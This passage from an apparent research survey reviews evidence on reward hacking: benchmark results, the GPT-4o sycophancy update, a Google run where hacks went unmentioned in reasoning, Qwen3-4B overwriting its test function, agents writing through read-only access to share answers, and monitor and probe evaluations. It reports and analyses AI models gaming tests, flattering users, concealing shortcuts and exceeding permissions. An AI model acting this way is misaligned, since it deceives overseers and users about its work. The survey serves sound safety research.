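The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. The paper describes a note in the folder as telling agents not to explore it, but the note as printed says only what the folder contains. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The monitor counts that run as a hack, the same as a run in which an agent silently copies the solution. The last two columns are better evidence of rule-breaking because the instructions were explicit, although GLM-5.2 once ran the forbidden files on the grounds that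 the rule banned only reading them.

All these rates are minimums, because the monitor can't detect hacks that the researchers didn't plant. They are also specific to this kind of loophole. Roth and colleagues ran four of the agents on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and an agent can pass only by cheating, the agents hacked 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. On EvilGenie, another coding benchmark, they hacked at most 2 per cent. GLM-5.2 hacked more than the other three in the terminal tasks but less on ImpossibleBench, so these benchmarks don't measure a single tendency to cheat.

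### Shortcuts in workflows and data

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 finished models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. A grader that the agent cannot access recomputes the right answer, and fixed rules check the agent's log for shortcuts, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. The exploit rate ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent.

Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from the same pretrained network. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four kinds of task. But Thaman notes that the models' later training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

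Protecting the grader's files, checking each step and tightening the output format cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in task success. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder versions of the tasks, including two that had no exploits on the standard versions.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the flaw in the data instead. An agent builds a model to predict a number and tries to improve its score on a public test set. In one task, the number is

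$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is a list of features and $b_e$ is a fixed offset for each entity $e$, such as a customer. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up their offsets. The hidden test has new customers, for whom the lookup is useless. A second task plants near-duplicate rows in the same way.

In the third task the labels are coin flips, so nothing can be learned from the features. This is almost pure regressional Goodhart. If an agent tries 100 sets of random guesses on a public test of 20 rows, the best set will get about 77 per cent right. On a test of 2,000 rows, it will get about 53 per cent right. Either way, it will average 50 per cent on new labels.

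Across seven agents, two language-model judges classified 57.1 per cent of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 per cent for the shared customers, 72.5 per cent for the near-duplicates and 16.3 per cent for the coin flips. The two judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs, and a judge from an unrelated model family gave an overall rate of 59.5 per cent.

The headline figure depends on a broad definition of hacking. The judges were told to count any submission with the expected gap between public and hidden scores, even if the agent had reached it through ordinary optimisation. Using a customer's identity is also a normal modelling choice unless the modeller knows that future customers will be new. But ignorance can't explain most of the cases, because in most hacked runs the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its own method. An explicit warning about such shortcuts also lowered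 the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent.

### Loopholes that nobody planted

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for existing loopholes in public benchmarks. They had reviewed one benchmark and noticed that agents could bypass over 15 per cent of its verifiers. They then told three models to pass 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without solving them as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a further round on the most promising tasks, they confirmed 331 tasks as hackable.

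In about 62 per cent of the 3,632 recorded hacks, the agent's work passed the tests but did nothing useful. The exploits were specific to each task, so a developer can't remove them all by fixing the software that runs the tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a more general flaw. Developers often build a coding task by copying a project's full repository and resetting it to an earlier date, and an agent may be able to recover the real fix from the copy.

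*Terminal Wrench* shows that loopholes exist, but it doesn't show how often agents use them unprompted, because its prompt asked for hacks. Its labels for the true outcome are also less certain than those in the planted testbeds, since a language model classified the attempts and people checked only some of them. In a separate test, a model acting as a monitor caught 82 per cent of hacks at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. It caught 44 per cent when the researchers removed the agents' commentary and left only their actions and the results.

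Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, relies more on execution. Each task comes from a real software bug with a known reference fix. Rajan had a model write wrong fixes that would pass the tests, then ran them and the reference on the same inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4, a fix that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests on 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks. With the stronger Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8 per cent. It was 32.0 per cent when Sonnet 5.5 wasn't given an excerpt of the reference fix, which a policy in training wouldn't have.

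A fix can differ without being wrong. The first two rates fall to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent when only differences on a case that the bug report describes are counted.

Rajan applied the same check to fixes that developers had used to train an open coding agent and had kept because they passed the tests. Of the 873 fixes Rajan examined, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the reference on a case in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong. Other models' estimates ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent, and no person labelled the cases. In 15 of the cases where the difference was harmless, the fix followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, so even a reference fix is an imperfect stand-in for the true reward.

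These are flaws that real training data rewarded. Rajan makes no claim about what they taught the model.

### Finished models and models in training

Few of these testbeds train a model on the flawed reward. Testing a finished model shows the effects of its earlier training, but not whether training on a particular flawed reward causes reward hacking.

| Testbed | Source of the flaw | Evidence of the true outcome | Trains on the flawed reward? |
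|---|---|---|---|
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Planted | Automatic flags | No |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | Planted | Automatic flags | No |
| Thaman | Weak grading set-up modelled on common practice | Recomputed answers and logs | No |
| Prasad and colleagues | Planted in the data | Hidden data and model judges | No |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Already present | Model judge, with spot checks | No |
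| Rajan | Already present | Comparison with a reference fix | No, but audits training data |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Write access to the test | Exact calculation | Yes |
| Beigi and colleagues | Three known weaknesses in the tests | Full set of tests | Yes |

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also trains models on a flawed coding evaluator. The researchers inspected 400 submissions that their rule had labelled as hacks and confirmed that all of them were. This is good evidence that the rule produces few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many hacks the rule missed.

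Whether a model learns to hack during training also depends heavily on the starting model. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the flawed reward, only two learned to hack. They then repeated the training with models that had first imitated about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which happened to contain cheating. Several models that had not learned to hack before now did, and one hacked in over 96 per cent of its final answers. When they removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage, that model's hacking stayed near zero.

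### Does a model represent the flaw before exploiting it?

Beigi and colleagues studied what a model learns about its grader during training. Their main model, with 14 billion parameters, was given programming problems but not the tests. At intervals, they showed it a fixed set of finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what would explain any difference. Two other language models scored the replies.

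| Measure | Training step at which it passed the threshold |
|---|---|
| Assessing whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the grader will accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the difference | 103 |
| Hacking in at least 25 per cent of answers | 164 |

So the model could describe the flaw well before it exploited it frequently, but it didn't necessarily understand the flaw before first exploiting it. In the paper's example, the model submits a hack at step 40, believing the solution is correct. By step 140, it acknowledges that the same trick doesn't solve the problem but submits it anyway because the tests will accept it. One plausible reading is that the model found the trick by chance, reward made it more common, and the model's later understanding helped make it more common still.

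The scores helped predict hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked in under 5 per cent of answers, 20 steps later those with high scores hacked in 37 per cent and those with low scores in 5 per cent. The researchers also found internal activity associated with the three abilities. Removing it lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected a separate measure of coding accuracy. The removal also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, so this activity seems to help the model fit its answers to the grader in general, not only to cheat.

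After the researchers fixed two of the grader's three weaknesses, the model moved to the remaining one. In another run, they switched to the true reward at about step 180, when the model was hacking in 40 per cent of answers. The rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps, but the model's knowledge of the flaw, as measured by the questions, hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking passed the 25 per cent threshold again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low hack rate after such a repair doesn't show that the model has forgotten the exploit.

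### What kind of error is this?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes between tests that accept wrong work because they check too little and agents that exploit leaked information. This distinction fits the Goodhart categories fairly well. A test suite that misses part of a bug is usually an extremal error of the model-insufficiency kind, because the tests were written with particular fixes in mind and a trained agent may submit quite different ones. Copying a leaked solution is a causal error. Thaman's results support that label, since closing off shortcuts removed most of the exploits without reducing success.

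An agent that can reason about the grader isn't necessarily adversarial, and none of these testbeds compares agents that have their own aims with agents that don't. But reasoning does widen the range of errors an agent can exploit. The Atari agent that kept its plane stationary found its bug by trial and error, while a coding agent can read about a loophole and use it on its first attempt.

A confident explanation also doesn't help a wrong program pass these graders' hidden tests, so the testbeds can't show whether training would teach an agent to mislead a hurried reviewer. Ghosh's grader does check whether an agent's report is true, but it checks only a few lines in a fixed format.

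The graders also don't change in response to the agent's behavior. Beigi and colleagues changed their grader at a preset step, regardless of what the model had done. In the two-player games, an agent can influence its opponent, but the opponent doesn't supply the reward.

The method also favours tasks whose answers a program can check. A program can verify that a bug is gone or that a forbidden file was opened, but not that code is easy to maintain or that a research report is insightful. For such open-ended work, developers rely on people or on models trained to imitate them, and these testbeds use neither as a source of reward.

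## Are adversarial errors the main problem in real training, and does their absence matter?

The complaint that testbeds neglect adversarial errors combines three claims: that testbeds mostly lack these errors, that they occur in real training, and that they are the main problem there. The first claim is true if "adversarial" means that an agent with its own aim exploits the proxy, because none of the testbeds described so far trains a policy to have an aim besides its reward. The claim is mostly false if the word is used more loosely. Many testbeds have policies that manipulate the proxy, and Bukharin and colleagues' small reward models had serious worst-case errors, although ordinary training rarely reached them.

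The other two claims are about what happens when companies train models, and there the evidence consists mostly of single episodes.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

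OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

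For example, suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If feedback has 30 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.1 to 6.9. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Changing only the weight makes the policy learn to flatter instead of being candid.

The error was therefore in a human signal, and probably also in the weight given to it. It resembles the weighting errors in the hand-written rewards, except that here one of the weighted terms was also biased towards agreement.

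OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they had the same bias. Before release, the company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers, and their usage. These users liked the model. The automatic evaluations also gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions.

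OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That would fit a policy-responsive reward source, but OpenAI's longer account gives no evidence that the model changed how users rated its later answers. A fixed preference for agreeable answers would be enough to explain the episode.

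Flattery is ordinary text, so this wasn't a worst-case input. One could call it manipulation, because it influences the person giving the rating. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had any goal besides approval.

### Silent shortcuts at Google

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent rarer. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

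If the 26 per cent rise also describes the number of hacks, the hacks that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled (from 11.2 to about 45.9 for every 100 hacks at the start), while those it mentioned fell by about a tenth. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned.

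The run had two separate reward errors. One part of the reward accepted shortcuts, and another discouraged the model from writing about them. The result looks like concealment and is adversarial in the manipulation sense, but it can happen without the policy wanting to hide anything. If a kind of sentence lowers the reward, training makes it rarer, just as training made the rewarded phrases in planted-bias experiments more common.

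### Does any case show a separate aim?

Tampering can arise without an adversary. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was rewarded for solving programming problems but could overwrite the function that tested its solutions. Nobody told it to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating. It learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the researchers observed, and then hacked 79 per cent of the time in their evaluation.

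Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German wiki from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were doing a web-lookup task and were meant to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write through their read access, then used the wiki to ask each other for answers, pool results and share techniques for getting around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

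All the behaviour Clark describes helped the agents with their assigned task, even though coordination among agents seems much more adversarial than flattery does. Copying an answer is a causal route to a good result, whether one agent finds the answer in a file or thousands of agents exchange it on a wiki. To show that the agents had a separate aim, the researchers would need to find agents giving up task success for something else.

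OpenAI has also published examples, from a model's written reasoning, of what it calls metagaming. In one hypothetical scenario, the instructions forbade the model to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considered using code anyway to guarantee an accurate answer, then considered whether anyone could detect this. It concluded that its overseers would see the code run and decided to comply.

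A model that reasons like this already knows much of what an adversary would need. But its stated motive for breaking the rule was accuracy, which a reward for correct answers would also favour. Repeating the scenario with the code hidden from the overseers would show whether the chance of discovery deterred the model. It wouldn't show a separate aim unless the model used the opportunity for something other than getting the answer right.

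| Case | Source of the error | Separate aim shown? | Manipulates the proxy? | Worst-case input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Human signal and its weight | No | Arguably | No |
| Google's small run | Accepted shortcuts, plus pressure on the reasoning | No | Arguably | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Tampering with the test | No | Yes | No |
| Agents on the wiki | Answers available from other agents | No | Arguably | No |

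Adversarial errors therefore do occur outside deliberately built testbeds if manipulation counts. If a separate aim is required, none of these cases qualifies.

### Can anyone measure "dominate"?

Showing that one kind of error dominates requires counting errors by kind over many training runs, or adding up how much each kind reduces true reward. OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o explain only a single update, and the passage that Cheng quotes covers only a single run and its comparison. Google's report has a section on specification gaming, cheating and overreach, but these terms describe a model's behavior and don't identify what was wrong with its reward. Clark notes that OpenAI says it is still working out when and how to share incidents of misalignment. The public record therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose and what outsiders happen to find.

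The nearest thing to a breakdown comes from outside the large laboratories. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an engineer describes several months of running systems that review contracts, legal compliance and code. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions for another and keeps a new version if it scores at least as well. The model's weights don't change, so this is a search over prompts and not training. Wahi found eleven types of failure and sorted them into four classes:

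- **Judge bias.** The language model that gives the scores is too lenient towards work that looks tidy.
- **Faulty metrics and software.** The code around the judge miscalculates or misreads a score.
- **Wrong reference labels.** In one case, a corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules in order to agree with it.
- **Reward hacking.** In one case, agents read stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68 per cent.

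An optimiser can exploit a proxy error with little intent, as one failure in an early prototype shows. The optimiser was supposed to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to those of human reviewers, but it replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to score against, the judge returned prose without ratings, and the software gave everything a default rating of 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the system kept the placeholder.

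A constant rating can have a lower average error than a judge that ranks code correctly. Suppose human reviewers rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge has them in the right order, but its average error is 1. A rating of 3 for all four has an average error of 0.5, even though it contains no information about which code is better.

Wahi's classes are a count of types and don't measure how often each type occurred or how much damage it did. One engineer's prompt searches are also a poor guide to the training of frontier models.

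Even a laboratory that recorded every hack it noticed would tend to undercount adversarial errors, because concealed errors are less likely to be noticed. Suppose a run contains 90 hacks that exploit careless checkers, of which the developers notice 80 per cent, and 10 that the agent carefully hides, of which they notice 10 per cent. The log will contain 72 careless-checker hacks and one concealed hack. Concealed hacks make up 10 per cent of all hacks but about 1 per cent of the log. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that adversarial errors are rare, though it is hardly evidence that they are common.

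Wahi's "canary cases" would help a little with this. They are test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score shows cheating. They detect leaked answers whatever the agent's motive, but they can't identify the motive.

The answer also depends on the source of reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* distinguishes automatic checks, which suit mathematics and code, from the learned reward models, rubrics and language-model judges that developers use for open-ended tasks. Other methods reward a model's own certainty, or agreement among its answers to the same question. A policy can maximize the agreement reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. A laboratory that trains mainly on program tests may well have different main errors from one that trains mainly on user ratings, so a single figure for "real training" might not mean much.

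### Worst-case errors in learned reward models

Real reward models certainly contain adversarial errors in the worst-case sense. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers, although they give random text low scores. This doesn't show how much such errors matter in ordinary training. One way to study that is to reduce the errors and see whether training improves.

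Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, altered the answers in a reward model's training data, for example by scrambling words or inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalised the model whenever an altered answer outscored the original. They combined several such methods, then tested whether an automated search could edit a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one.

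| Kind of edit | Search succeeds, ordinary reward model | Search succeeds, after combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93% | 63% |
| Replacements chosen using the reward model's internals | 95% | 65% |
| Natural-looking replacements from a language model | 99% | 97% |

The search had up to 512 steps per answer, and the researchers argue that shorter searches make reward models seem safer than they are. The combined training also made successful searches take longer, even for the natural-looking edits. But no method fully protected against any kind of attack.

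Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. Policies trained on the more robust reward models moved less far from the starting model. A language-model judge rated their answers better than the other policy's in about 46 per cent of comparisons and worse in 39 to 43 per cent, with the rest tied. The difference was statistically significant but modest.

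Better accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. The most heavily treated reward model fitted ordinary comparisons worse than the untreated one, yet the judge still preferred the policies trained on it. The most likely explanation is that ordinary training runs into some of the errors an attacker would look for, but that these errors account for only a small part of the difference between a good policy and a bad one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiment had no known true reward and the judge may share some of the reward models' preferences.

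Tamber and colleagues call the policy an "adaptive adversary", but their policies had no aim besides the reward. The result is therefore evidence about worst-case errors, not about agents with other aims.

### Why the omission might not matter

A fixed reward function gives an answer the same score whatever the motive behind it. Adding an adversary to the testbed therefore seems unnecessary if training is strong enough to find the answers that the function most overrates. Wahi's empty rubric is an example, since a search that optimized only the score found a flaw that nobody had thought of. Wahi concludes that such a search exploits an evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out.

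This argument is right when a reward model's errors are far larger than the whole range of the true reward. If the true reward always lies between 0 and 1, the error on the answer with the highest proxy score is at most 1 below the largest error on any answer. That gap is small compared with the errors themselves, so maximising the proxy comes very close to finding the worst one.

The argument fails when the true reward can vary a lot among answers with similar scores, as with these three invented answers:

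| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Padded | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Sabotaged | 9 | −20 | 29 |

Training on the proxy selects the padded answer, which loses 3 points of true reward compared with the careful one. An agent that wants to do damage, and needs a score of at least 9 to avoid attention, picks the sabotaged answer, which loses 29 points. Training won't select the sabotaged answer however hard the experimenter optimises the proxy.

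This matters most for graders with a maximum score. A test suite typically passes or fails a program, so a sound program and one with a hidden back door can both get full marks. As with two actions that leave the same log, only an agent with a goal of its own has a reason to prefer one over the other.

The experimenter can still study such an agent's options without building one. Let $c$ be the lowest proxy reward that an agent can afford. The worst true reward it can cause is

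$$W(c) = \min\{R^*(y) : \hat{R}(y) \ge c\},$$

where $y$ ranges over all the answers it could give. In the table, $W(9)$ is −20 and $W(10)$ is 6. A testbed with a known true reward makes it possible to search for $W(c)$ directly, by training a policy to lower the true reward while keeping the proxy reward above $c$. Bukharin and colleagues' search came close to this, since it looked for answers that one reward model scored high and another scored low.

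No agent that must earn $c$ can do worse than $W(c)$, so this limit addresses the complaint about missing adversaries. But a search that fails to find the worst answer will make the evaluator seem safer than it is. The limit also applies only while the agent needs the score, whereas Demski and Garrabrant's adversary behaves well during the test and misbehaves afterward.

### Why it might matter

Gao and colleagues warned that their fitted curves may stop working once policies can manipulate the proxy. An agent pursuing a goal could also do serious harm while changing the average gold score and KL divergence too little for an experimenter to notice on a curve. Suppose a policy behaves as before except on one prompt in a thousand, where it always gives a sabotaged answer that the starting model would have given about once in 500 million attempts. This adds only 0.02 nats to the average KL divergence.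 If each sabotaged answer scores 29 points lower than the usual answer, the average true reward falls by 0.03.

But Gao and colleagues were writing about manipulation, and today's coding agents can already manipulate their graders without a separate aim. Their warning is therefore a good reason to repeat the measurements with more capable policies, though it doesn't by itself show that experimenters also need policies with separate aims.

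A safeguard that works for one kind of failure may not work for another. Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could detect deception. On models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, it reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On the models Wen and colleagues had trained with ordinary human-feedback methods, the probe did no better than chance.

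The probe worked on deliberate deception but failed on the unplanned kind, which shows that success on one kind of model is a poor guarantee of success on another. But the result is weak support for the complaint about testbeds, because it concerns the opposite direction. Most testbeds contain unplanned exploitation of a reward, so their users need to know whether a safeguard that works there will also work on deliberate deception.

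The doubts about Wen and colleagues' setup weaken the result further. On the reading task, the policy received only about a tenth of the average passage. A model that lacks the information to check its answer may have no internal sign of deception for a probe to find. In that case, a chance-level score would be little evidence of how well the probe works.

Showing that the omission is harmless would require showing that conclusions from existing testbeds still hold when an adversary is added. An experimenter could compare remedies such as ensembles, KL penalties and monitors, first with ordinary policies and then with equally capable agents that have their own aims. If the same remedies worked best in both cases, and a direct search for $W(c)$ found at least as much harm as the agents caused, building adversaries into every testbed would add little.

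To show that the omission is serious, someone would need to find a remedy that works on the ordinary policies but fails on the agents with aims when the evaluator and the level of capability are the same. They would also need evidence that ordinary training gives models such aims often enough to matter. The episodes at OpenAI and Google don't provide it, because the pursuit of reward is enough to explain each of them.
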